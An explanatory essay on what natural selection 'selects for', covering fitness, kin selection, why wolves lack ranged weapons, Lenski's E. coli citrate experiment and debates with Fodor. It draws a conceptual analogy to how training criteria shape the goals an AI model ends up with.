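# Selection pressure and realised traits: why organisms and trained AI systems may not end up with what they are selected for

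## What does it mean to say that a trait is selected for?

In natural selection, an inherited trait becomes more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry it leave more or fewer descendants. Biologists say that a trait was "selected for" when this process favoured it. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence also apply the phrase to AI models, since training likewise keeps the changes that improve some score. They look to evolution for hints about what goals a trained model will end up with. But "selected for" has at least three meanings, and an argument that works with one of them can fail with another.

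### Variation, inheritance and reproduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples. Some wolves have longer legs than others. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more pups than short-legged wolves, and their pups tend to have long legs too. The next generation then contains a larger share of long-legged wolves, and the process repeats.

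The example contains the three ingredients of natural selection: variation, inheritance and a difference in reproduction. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the list its best-known form in the 1970s, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds much the same combination at the core of later summaries. The list is good enough for most purposes, but it has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Godfrey-Smith's own counterexample, in which two variants have equal numbers of offspring but one spreads because it has them in half the time.

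Selection stops if any of its ingredients is missing, but the population can still change, and a trait can become common without being selected for. Teaching material from the University of Utah describes a bear that leaves droppings in a meadow. The wildflowers nearby grow larger, but their seeds grow into ordinary flowers once the nutrients run out, because the larger size isn't inherited. In another example, a storm carries a few birds to an island, and one with an orange beak happens to have many descendants. A few generations later orange beaks are common there, although they didn't help any bird survive.

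New variants come from mutation (copying errors and other changes in the genes) and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Neither process is guided by what would benefit the organism, so selection can act only on the variants that happen to arise.

### Fitness and selection pressure

In its simplest definition, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves for the next generation. An essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, illustrates this with invented numbers for the peppered moth (*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*). In its example, 1% of a light-coloured moth's offspring survive to breed and each survivor has 300 offspring on average, so the fitness of the light moths is 0.01 × 300 = 3. Dark moths are harder for birds to spot in a city black with soot,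 so 1.33% of their offspring survive, which gives them a fitness of about 4.

Nobody watching the moths would notice a difference in survival of a third of a percentage point, but if the two types start out equal in number, the dark ones make up almost 90% of the population seven generations later. The change is this fast because it depends on the ratio between the two survival rates. In the same way, a type with a fitness of 2 becomes more common if the rest of the population has a fitness of 1, but rarer if the rest has a fitness of 3.

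Selection pressure is how much a difference in a trait changes the expected number of descendants. The dark moths have, on average, a third more offspring per generation than the light ones, which is strong pressure. Most real differences in offspring number are much smaller, and their effects take many generations to show. The definition uses the expected number because the actual number also depends on luck, and even a well-camouflaged moth may fly into a spider's web.

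Selection often makes a population better at reproducing, but it can also do the opposite, because it depends only on how variants do against their current rivals. The essay takes an example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. Some fruit bushes evolve a trunk, shade their neighbours and take the water and nutrients that the dying neighbours leave behind, so the trunk spreads. Once every plant has one, they all shade each other, and each grows wood with energy it used to put into fruit, so the average plant has fewer offspring than before.

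### Inclusive fitness

Counting only an organism's own offspring leaves some behaviour unexplained. A ground squirrel that spots a predator gives an alarm call, which warns nearby squirrels but exposes the caller. If only the caller's own offspring counted, selection should often have eliminated the call. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton realised that a gene can also spread by causing its bearer to help relatives, because they carry copies of the same genes.

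Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours helping:

rB > C

Here C is the cost to the helper, measured in offspring the helper doesn't have. B is the benefit to the relative, measured in extra offspring. Their relatedness is r, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. Say an animal helps its full sister raise three extra young, and so has one fewer of its own. Then rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This exceeds the cost of 1, so a gene for this sort of helping will spread. With only two extra young, rB would equal C, and helping would give the gene no advantage.

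Counting gene copies gives the same answer. A child carries a particular gene of its parent with probability one half, and a niece or nephew with probability one quarter. Three extra nieces therefore carry 0.75 copies of the gene on average, compared with the 0.5 that the missing child would have carried. Hamilton concluded in a short paper on altruistic behaviour that an animal acting on this principle would give up its life to save more than two brothers, but not to save fewer.

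An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through the help or harm it gives to relatives, weighted by relatedness (r). *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) uses this quantity in place of ordinary fitness when relatives interact. To calculate it, one starts with the number of the organism's own offspring, removes the effect of others' help or harm on that number, and adds the organism's effects on others' offspring, each multiplied by r. The three extra nieces therefore count towards the helper's total and not the sister's, which avoids counting them twice.

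Biologists have argued about this for years, sometimes bitterly. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, tries to reconcile the two sides and concedes points to both. Inclusive fitness calculations assume that an organism's reproductive success can be divided into separate parts, each caused by a single individual. Birch thinks this is unlikely to be exactly true of any real population but is roughly true where selection is weak, and he follows Hamilton in thinking that weak selection is what builds complex adaptations. He also grants that the most general version of Hamilton's rule is close to a tautology. It resembles the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes, which is true and useful for sorting explanations but makes no predictions.

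This does not imply that the squirrel calculates anything. Hamilton wrote only that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". A squirrel that calls whenever it sees a hawk, in a place where most of its neighbours are kin, will largely behave as Hamilton's rule predicts even if it has no idea what kin are.

### Three meanings of "selected for"

Selection sorts among variants that exist. Darwin's wolves included some with long legs and some with short legs, so selection could sort them by leg length. No wolf has ever had a weapon that kills at long range, so selection could not act on that trait. A wolf with such a weapon would presumably eat better than other wolves and raise more pups. Someone might therefore say that there was selection for the weapon, meaning only that it would have raised fitness had it appeared.

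The philosopher Elliott Sober defines "selection for" causally: there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, imagines a population in which some animals have hearts and others don't. The animals with hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. Both traits spread together because the same animals have them, but only pumping blood helps them survive, so there is selection for pumping blood and not for making noise.

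Sober was answering Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, whose book *What Darwin Got Wrong* denies that this distinction can hold. If two traits always occur together, they argue, a mindless process can't favour one over the other. They do accept that science can find out which of two things is a cause, as when we learn whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. Sober replies that a claim about "selection for" is a causal claim of this kind. We could stop some animals' hearts from pumping but let them thump, muffle the thump in others but let their hearts pump, and see which animals do worse. That seems right, and it means that two traits can be inseparable throughout a population's history even though only one of them helped the organisms survive and reproduce.

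What a trait did in the past can also differ from what it does now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes how feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then helped to keep their owners warm, and only later became useful for flying. Some philosophers define a trait's function by the past effects that selection favoured, while others define it by what the trait now tends to contribute to its own survival in the population. The two definitions can therefore assign feathers different functions.

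In the remaining sense, what is selected for is the selection criterion, the measure that determines which variants persist. When people say that evolution selects for inclusive fitness, they mean that inclusive fitness is the criterion for every heritable difference, whether in fur, teeth or temperament, and not that it is one of those differences.

People disagree about whether selection aims at fitness. The essay on moths imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets mostly pale ones breed. In its made-up numbers, each copy of the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. The breeder was aiming at pale moths, not at fitness, and the two figures show how strongly. The essay concludes that fitness measures how hard selection pushes on a trait and is not what selection aims at. In an online discussion of this argument,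 *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, one commenter replies with the example of a species that moves from a cold region to a warm one. Selection favours first long fur and then short fur, but it favours inclusive fitness the whole time, and to some extent these are different descriptions of the same process. Both views are reasonable, and they agree about what happens to the fur. It is a mistake, however, to treat fitness as one more trait that the animals ought to have.

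Arguments can shift from one meaning of "selected for" to another. "A long-range weapon would have helped wolves, so evolution selected for it, so wolves should have it" uses a benefit to imaginary wolves to predict what real wolves have, and omits the step in which the variant has to arise. "Evolution selected people for inclusive fitness, so people should want to maximise it" treats the criterion for selection as a motive. Wanting to maximise one's inclusive fitness is a possible trait, as long legs are. For there to have been selection for it in Sober's sense, some of our ancestors must have had this want, and it must have caused them to leave more descendants than their neighbours. The fact that inclusive fitness was the criterion doesn't show that anyone ever had this want.

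The same confusion can also occur in the opposite direction. Selection favoured parents who cared about their children, and most parents do care about them. We can infer the second fact from the first because caring had effects that selection could act on. But we can't infer that parents are pursuing inclusive fitness.

Realised traits, the properties that organisms actually end up with, can differ from what selection favours in two ways. A missing trait is one that selection would have favoured but that never arose, like the wolf's weapon. A substitute trait is one that arose because it went along with the selection criterion, but that isn't a pursuit of the criterion itself. Most human motives look like this. Salamon and Rayhawk give the everyday example of a teacher who chooses the student with the best score on one algebra exam. The criterion is the exam score, but the teacher usually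 gets a student who is good at algebra in general. This substitute is welcome, though others can be less so.

### How training an AI model works

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes an input, such as a piece of text, and produces an output, such as a guess about the next word. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. These start out more or less random, so the output is useless until training adjusts them.

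The adjustment relies on a measure of how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For a language model, the usual loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is the negative logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. If the probability had been 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

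Gradient descent is the standard way of bringing the loss down. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a toy model has one weight w and a loss of (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Real training repeats this process on enormous amounts of text, adjusting billions of weights at each step.

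Many tasks have no single right answer to compare with, so developers also use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a program or a person scores each one. This score is called the reward. The training procedure then changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a model writes ten versions of a computer program and three pass the tests. The update makes whatever the model did in those three more likely. If all three also began with a long comment, long comments may become more likely too, much as the heart's thumping came along with its pumping.

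Loss and reward are selection criteria, like inclusive fitness. They determine which changes to the weights stay. A model's learned goal is whatever the finished model's behaviour is directed at, if anything. It is a property of the model, as a motive is a property of an animal. The learned goal may match the selection criterion, but nothing in the training procedure copies the formula for the loss into the model as something to pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in the *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* discussion, insists that even very hard training on an exact loss function doesn't by itself create an AI that continues to pursue that function in new circumstances.

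A disagreement about AlphaGo in the same discussion illustrates the distinction. AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level by being rewarded for winning. One participant holds that such consistent reward shaped the program towards a single goal, a board on which it has won. Another predicts that anyone who could read AlphaGo's inner workings would find little abstract pursuit of victory, and instead many separate tendencies that together cover most situations in Go. Knowing what earned the reward doesn't settle the disagreement, because either kind of program would have won the same games and received the same reward.

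## Why did wolves never evolve a sniper's weapon?

A wolf kills by running an animal down and biting it. Many chases fail, and an elk or a moose can injure a wolf badly with one kick. A wolf that could kill from two hundred metres away would avoid the chase and the risk of being kicked, but no wolf has an organ that can do this.

Some wolves starve, so a long-range weapon would have helped them, and there is no sign that armed wolves once existed and died out. To explain why wolves lack one, we need to know which variants arise among them and what happens to a new variant while it is still rare.

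### Pigs without wings

Jerry Fodor, one of the two critics of natural selection whom Sober was answering, gave a similar example in a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, where he asked why pigs have no wings. Pigs lack wings, Fodor wrote, "because there's no place on pigs to put them". Nobody thinks that winged pigs once lived and did badly. A flying pig would also need a lighter body, different muscles, a different metabolism and some way to navigate in three dimensions. Selection works by accumulating small changes, so it can't redesign a pig from scratch.

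Fodor thought this counted against natural selection as the main explanation of what organisms are like (alongside his separate argument that selection can't distinguish between correlated traits). Several academics wrote to the magazine to object, though they didn't dispute his point about the pigs. Ian Cross, who teaches music at Cambridge, pointed out that the essay never mentions variation, Darwin's starting point. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that nobody believes every imaginable animal can evolve. Jerry Coyne, a biologist, and Philip Kitcher, a philosopher, argued that limits of this kind supplement selection rather than replace it. For example, the way an eye develops may explain why our retina lies behind its own blood vessels and nerves, but not why we have eyes.

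The critics have the stronger argument. Selection is even part of Fodor's own explanation, because pigs can't evolve into flying animals unless every intermediate form survives and breeds. His example shows that selection alone doesn't explain which traits are absent, but it doesn't show that selection fails to explain the traits that are present.

Wings aren't out of reach for every animal, either. Black (2007), in *Fodor's Non-Selection of Species*, replies that powered flight has evolved at least three times among tetrapods, the group that includes mammals, birds and reptiles, and always began with small animals that probably lived in trees. A trait is reachable if selection can get to it from the current starting point through variants that actually occur and are kept. Wings were reachable for those animals but aren't for pigs, even though a pig might gain just as much from flying.

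### Selection on a trait that no animal has

Animal and plant breeders use a short formula, the breeder's equation, to predict the result of one generation of selection:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the trait's average among the animals that breed and its average in the whole population. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in the trait that comes from the kind of genetic differences parents pass on.

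Suppose a population of wolves runs at 55 km/h on average, and those that breed average 57 km/h. Then the selection differential, S, is 2 km/h. If heritability, h², is 0.3, the response to selection, R, is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 km/h, and the next generation averages 55.6 km/h. The other 1.4 km/h of the parents' advantage came from things like good food, which their pups don't inherit. If food explained all of the differences in speed, h² would be 0 and the pups would be no faster than the previous generation, however many slow wolves starved.

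For a long-range weapon, the selection differential S is 0, because no wolf has such a weapon, whether or not it breeds. Heritability is undefined, since it is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences, and this trait doesn't vary.

Selection can still take a population beyond what it contains today. Many genes affect running speed, sexual reproduction keeps combining them in new ways, and mutation adds new versions. After enough generations, the average wolf could be faster than the fastest wolf of the original population. Breeders produced both Great Danes and chihuahuas from wolves by much the same process. But this works only because some wolves in each generation are a little faster than others, and wolves have no such variation in shooting ability.

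A second formula follows the share of a population that belongs to some type:

p′ = p × w / w̄

Here p is the type's share now, p′ is its share in the next generation, w is its fitness, and w̄ is the average fitness of the population. The formula is exact when offspring are copies of their parent, and sexual reproduction complicates it without changing the point. If 1% of the population belongs to a type with a fitness of 2, and everyone else has a fitness of 1, the average is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01. The type's share then nearly doubles in one generation, from 1% to 0.01 × 2 / 1.01, or about 1.98%.

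If p is 0, then p′ is also 0, whether w is 2 or 2,000. Selection can only change how common an existing variant is, so the first copy must come from mutation or from an immigrant from another population. Similarly, reinforcement learning can't reward a behaviour that a model never tries.

### Most good mutations disappear

Even when a helpful mutation occurs, it usually vanishes. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers a 1% advantage (s = 0.01). In a population of steady size, an ordinary gene copy leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, and the new mutation leaves 1.01. But its first carrier may drown, or its pups may all inherit the other version of the gene. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, as random counts usually do, the chance of leaving none is e^(−1.01), or about 36%.

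To find the chance that the mutation survives in the long run, call that chance u. The mutation disappears only if the line of descent from every one of its copies dies out. This gives

1 − u = e^(−(1 + s)u)

When s is small, the solution is close to u = 2s, as the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in the 1920s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of spreading through the whole population, which biologists call fixation. About 98% of such mutations disappear.

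Biologists call these random changes in a gene's frequency genetic drift, and drift has more influence in small populations. In a population of N breeding animals, each with two copies of every gene, a mutation that doesn't affect fitness reaches fixation with probability 1/(2N). For 10,000 animals that is 0.005%, so a 1% advantage makes a mutation about 400 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. For 50 animals the neutral mutation's chance is 1%, and a 1% advantage raises this only to about 2.3%. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection when the advantage, s, is below about 1/(2N). Blount (2011) notes in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that drift can also make harmful mutations common.

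But bad luck can't be the main reason wolves lack a sniper's weapon. The same mutation may occur repeatedly, and with a 2% chance each time, fifty occurrences give better than even odds that at least one succeeds. A working weapon would also bring far more than a 1% advantage. If it raised the number of surviving pups by half, a single armed wolf would have about a 58% chance of founding a lasting line, according to the formula for u. Chance is more likely to eliminate the slight improvements from which a weapon would have to be built.

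### Half a weapon

A long-range weapon needs a projectile, some way to propel it at great speed, and the eyesight and nervous system to aim it. A wolf with only a barrel would have to carry the extra weight and get no benefit from it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon needed just two mutations, that each occurs in one birth in a million, and that 100,000 wolves are born every year. If neither mutation is useful alone, the weapon may not appear until a pup happens to be born with both, which would occur once in a trillion births, or about once every ten million years. If the first mutation is useful by itself and spreads to every wolf, the second needs to occur only once in the next million births, which takes about ten years. The ten-million-year estimate is too high, because a harmless mutation can persist in a few families until the second one occurs. But a real weapon would need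 far more than two mutations, and if the early ones were harmful, selection would keep removing them.

So complex organs mostly evolve where the early stages are already useful, often for something other than their later use. Feathers, for example, kept animals warm before any of them flew. Even then, complex features can take a long time to evolve. Blount reviews a study by Dick and colleagues of cheilostome bryozoans, tiny sea animals that live in colonies. Some of them evolved a hard shield over their soft front, which hampers feeding, and a water-filled sac that compensates for this. Both features depended on a set of spines that had to evolve first. One appeared 22 million years after the spines, and the other 33 million years after. Yet both evolved more than once, and Dick and colleagues concluded that such traits are very likely to appear eventually, with history affecting only when.

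A larger survey seems to support this. Blount reports that the biologist Geerat Vermeij listed 78 major innovations in the history of life and found that 55 of them had evolved several times. The other 23 seem to have evolved only once, but they are older on average, so evidence of other occurrences may have been lost. Vermeij concluded that the broad features of evolution are repeatable. However, his list could include only innovations that evolved at least once, so it can't be used to estimate how many useful traits, like the wolf's weapon, never evolved.

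### Bodies are hard to rebuild

Mutations alter how an embryo grows, which makes some changes common and others very rare. Biologists call such limits developmental constraints. A mutation can easily give a wolf slightly longer legs, because the embryo already grows legs and only has to grow them for longer. Birds and bats fly with modified forelimbs, so a pig with wings and four legs would need a third pair of limbs, and no known mutation gives a mammal a working third pair.

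Dennett and Fodor disagreed about where these constraints come from. Dennett wrote that the way embryos develop is a product of earlier natural selection, and Fodor replied that this assumes what is in dispute. Whoever is right, selection today can act only on the variants that wolf embryos produce.

Blount argues that an environment almost certainly permits far more outcomes than a population can reach from its starting point. The population's history rules out some outcomes and makes others easier to reach. What would help a wolf is therefore a poor guide to what wolves will evolve.

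A weapon that fired hard enough to kill an elk might also need a lot of tissue, which the wolf would have to grow, feed and carry around. Wolves already have teeth, stamina and a pack, so the benefit is only what the weapon would add to them. In the imaginary case, we assume that the full-strength weapon is still worth the energy it takes. But an early version that fired weakly would take nearly as much energy to carry and bring in almost nothing.

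### Animals that do shoot

Some animals have evolved ranged weapons. If the explanation above is right, each stage in the evolution of those weapons should have been of some use.

Archerfish spit jets of water at insects on overhanging plants to knock them into the water. Many fish suck in and blow out water when they feed, and triggerfish blow jets at sea urchins to turn them over. The archerfish's ancestors could plausibly have squirted at prey under water first, and later at prey just above the surface. The only evidence for this is that other fish do similar things, since no series of fossils shows the jets getting longer.

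Spitting cobras spray venom at the eyes of animals that threaten them. Their ancestors already had venom, hollow fangs and muscles that squeeze the venom glands. In spitting cobras, the hole in the fang faces further forward, so the venom sprays forward. The family tree of cobras and their near relatives suggests that spitting evolved three separate times. This is better evidence that the step from biting to spitting is short, although it doesn't explain what first made a weak spit useful.

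Bombardier beetles mix chemicals from two chambers in the abdomen, and the reaction fires a nearly boiling spray. Many other beetles defend themselves with irritating chemicals of the same family but no explosion. One living bombardier, *Metrius contractus*, has something close to an intermediate stage of the weapon. Instead of firing a jet, it produces a hot froth that clings to its body. *Metrius* isn't the ancestor of the other bombardiers, but it shows that a beetle can live well with a less powerful version, contrary to the common creationist argument that the weapon would be useless, or fatal to its owner, if any part were missing.

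In all three cases the animal already had a fluid that was useful on contact, so each extra centimetre of range could help a little. These weapons reach a couple of metres at most. A wolf has no comparable fluid. Its saliva doesn't hurt an elk on contact, so projecting it slightly further wouldn't help.

Humans have rifles, but no gene for making them. Selection gave our ancestors hands, large brains and an unusual ability to learn from each other, and people with much the same genes as ours then lived for tens of thousands of years without guns. People teach each other to make guns, so the knowledge can spread within a single generation. Gunsmiths can also plan ahead. They can make a barrel that is useless until they add the lock and stock, whereas natural selection can't preserve a useless part for its future use.

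### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Nobody can rerun the evolution of wolves, but researchers can rerun evolution in bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory started twelve identical populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive.

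The liquid also contains citrate, another possible food, but ordinary *E. coli* can't feed on it when oxygen is present. Each flask holds about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, according to the concentrations given in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016). From the first day, a cell in any of the twelve flasks that could feed on citrate would have had a large food supply to itself.

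One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. Weak citrate users appeared just before generation 31,500. Shortly after generation 33,000, much better ones became dominant, and the population grew several-fold. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability even after 70,000 generations. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, still knew of no other case.

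The decisive mutation was an ordinary accident. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, read the genomes of bacteria from different points in the population's history. They found that a stretch of DNA had been copied twice in a row, which put the gene under the control of a promoter (a DNA switch) that is active when oxygen is present.

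Citrate use took more than 30,000 generations to evolve, perhaps because the mutation is extremely rare and one population got lucky, or perhaps because earlier mutations had to prepare the way. If it was only luck, the original bacteria should have been as likely to produce the mutation as their descendants. Blount and colleagues tested this by reviving frozen bacteria from different dates and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, though still very rarely. So the population's earlier history had made the trait more likely to evolve.

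It is less clear what that history consisted of. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, point to bacteria that had adapted to feeding on acetate, which other cells release as waste. This changed their metabolism so that access to citrate went from harmful to slightly beneficial. If so, the trait could not evolve until its first stage stopped being harmful. But Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the citrate mutation into strains from throughout the first 31,500 generations and found a slight benefit already in the original ancestor. They think competition mattered more. *E. coli* in these flasks doesn't mix its genes by sex, so a useful variant tends to be lost when a more useful one is spreading in other cells, and early in the experiment large improvements were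 still common. Turner and colleagues also think that citrate users could persist partly because such improvements had become rarer.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues argue that the wait was long because of how Lenski's laboratory runs the experiment. They grew *E. coli* in flasks where citrate was the only food, or where a little glucose or glycerol ran out after about six generations and the cells were left there for the rest of the week. They obtained 46 independent citrate users. Some appeared in as few as 12 generations, and efficient ones appeared within 100. Bacteria without the gene for the citrate transporter never evolved to use citrate.

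Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tested Lenski's own starting strain, with citrate at Lenski's concentration, and 6 of 12 flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks. This is their most telling result, but five of those six flasks contained glycerol, and only one contained glucose as Lenski's do. All six produced only weak citrate users. The researchers attribute this weakness to a defect that makes the strain bad at recovering succinate, a nutrient that cells release in exchange for citrate.

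Their explanation depends on an intermediate stage, in which a cell has several copies of the transporter gene and can take in a little citrate. The extra copies are a disadvantage while there is glucose and help only after it runs out. In Lenski's flasks the advantage lasts only until the next daily transfer, when the cell faces fresh glucose and faster-growing rivals. In the weekly flasks such cells could keep growing slowly while the others starved, long enough for some to acquire the more effective mutation.

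Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among trillions of ancestral cells, while Van Hofwegen and colleagues got them from the same strain in six of twelve small flasks. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is the different food and the long starvation. If so, both groups are partly right, because earlier mutations did make the trait easier to evolve in Lenski's population, and a different feeding schedule could have let it evolve from the start.

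Van Hofwegen and colleagues also estimate how rare the trait is when nothing selects for the steps towards it. A cell would need both the transporter change and a further mutation that lets it recover succinate. They put the chance of a cell having both at about 1 in 10¹⁴, and Lenski's laboratory had grown close to 10¹⁴ cells by then. At 100,000 births a year, wolves would take a billion years to produce that many pups.

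## When selection works on one measure, what else can it produce?

A breeder who keeps only the best-laying hens knows the selection criterion exactly but can't tell from it what later generations will be like, because a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours either by being more productive herself or by keeping them away from the food. The outcome also depends on which variants occur. Wolves, for example, lack a long-range weapon because the variants that would lead to one don't arise. When useful variants occur, several may score equally well, and each may bring other traits with it.

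### Small balls and green balls

Elliott Sober, whose causal definition of "selection for" separates the heart's pumping from its thumping, also has a simpler illustration, a child's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and several platforms, each with smaller holes than the one above. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes a version in which the smallest balls are also the green ones, so every ball at the bottom is green.

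Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait, where the trait causes its bearers' success, from selection of a trait, where its bearers have higher average fitness than the rest for whatever reason. The toy therefore selects for smallness, and there is selection of green balls only because the small balls are green. A large ball painted green would stay at the top.

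Luque objects that a sieve is a misleading picture of selection, because selection doesn't have to remove anything. He replaces the toy with a computer game in which each blue ball becomes three in every generation and each red ball becomes two. No ball disappears, but by the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and only 53 red ones. The distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" still applies, because the balls are all the same size but their size doesn't explain why the blue ones become more common.

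Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used architecture to make a related point in 1979. In St Mark's in Venice, the arches that hold up a dome leave tapering triangular spaces where they meet, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. Anyone who puts a dome on arches gets these spaces, though the decoration fits them so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them for it. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists were too quick to invent a separate benefit for every trait, when some traits are by-products of others. For example, the redness of blood is a by-product of the way haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, absorbs light, so we don't need to find a benefit of redness to explain it.

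### Fodor's polar bears

In a 2007 essay, Jerry Fodor used polar bears to illustrate his argument about inseparable traits. A white bear in the Arctic also matches its surroundings, so he asked which of the two traits selection had favoured. Unlike a breeder, natural selection has no intentions that could settle the question.

Several people replied in letters to the London Review of Books that causes settle which trait was selected for. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed to mountain hares and ptarmigan, which change colour with the seasons. Matching the background helps all these animals, while being white helps only where the background is white. Tim Lewens, another philosopher, proposed dyeing the bears green. If they did just as well, that would be evidence that selection had favoured warm fur and the colour came with it. Lewens admitted that his test can't separate being white from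 matching the snow, but saw no problem, since being white is how a polar bear matches the snow. Coyne and Kitcher imagined that all the pale ancestral bears happened to be born on a Thursday. Nobody would conclude that there was selection for Thursday births, because the day of birth played no part in how the bears caught seals.

Fodor answered that people can tell two traits apart by dyeing a bear or comparing it with a hare, but selection can't. In the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini complain that the theory includes only correlations between traits and success, and two traits that always occur together are equally correlated with success. They also think Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" means "caused reproductive success", they argue, then saying that a trait was selected for because it caused reproductive success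 explains nothing.

Neither answer is convincing. Fodor accepted that Sober's toy selects for one property and not the other because of how the toy works. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature shouldn't also determine which property is selected for. A seal that spots a dark bear against the snow escapes whether or not anyone has run an experiment. The charge of emptiness fails too, because biologists use a trait's past effects to explain why it is common today. That explanation isn't true by definition, since genetic drift can also make a trait common.

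Fodor also argued that there are no laws of selection because being big, for example, is not in general fitter than being small. Sober replies that the laws have to mention the environment. His example is a model by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If a population mates at random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, selection favours parents who produce equal numbers of each over parents who produce mostly daughters.

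One of Fodor's later examples is harder to dismiss. Suppose every big tail that a peahen ever sees is also colourful. She might prefer big tails or colourful ones, and either preference would lead her to the same mates and the same number of chicks. In the heart example, one animal had both traits and only one of them helped. Here different peahens could have different preferences, but there is no selection for one over the other because both lead to equal reproduction. Real peahens will still have some particular preference, which depends on what sort of preference their brains most easily develop. It will start to matter when a male with a big, dull tail turns up.

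Frogs are the standard example in philosophy. The blog post *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection* (2010) discusses whether a frog is adapted to catch flies or to catch small, dark, moving objects. One commenter suggests throwing it raisins. If the frog snaps at them, it has a substitute trait, snapping at anything small, dark and moving, which works well in a pond where nearly everything of that kind is food. A frog that could recognise real flies would catch hardly any more of them there.

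### Breeding beetles for small groups

In a breeding experiment the criterion is known and fixed, so researchers can see what else changes. Michael Wade's experiment with flour beetles grew out of an old dispute about whether animals limit their own breeding. Some biologists of the mid-twentieth century believed that predators had evolved to have fewer young to avoid exhausting their prey. But selfish neighbours also eat the prey that restrained predators spare. Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* cites a simulation in which restraint reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, while a wholly restrained group does twice as well as a wholly selfish one. Restrained and selfish animals coexist in groups of 25, but selfish animals take over completely in groups of 50.

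Strong selection between groups is rare in nature, but Wade (1976) created it in the laboratory for *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*. He started each colony with 16 adult beetles and counted the adults after 37 days. In some lines he founded the next round from the colonies with the fewest adults, and in others from the colonies with the most. In a control series he didn't choose between colonies.

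After nine rounds of selection, beetle colonies in the lines selected for small size averaged 20 adults, and those in the lines selected for large size averaged 178, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The control colonies shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributed this decline to selection among individuals within each colony, which evidently favoured beetles that reduced the colony's numbers. The lines selected for large size therefore mostly avoided the decline rather than growing.

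Wade selected colonies by their number of adults. A colony can have few adults because the beetles lay fewer eggs, develop more slowly, or eat each other's young. Yudkowsky writes that the adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, where earlier biologists would have expected peaceful restraint. But Wade reported changes in egg-laying, development time and body weight as well as cannibalism, and thought that these changes explained part of the difference between the lines. Some of the beetles may therefore have become less fertile as well as more cannibalistic.

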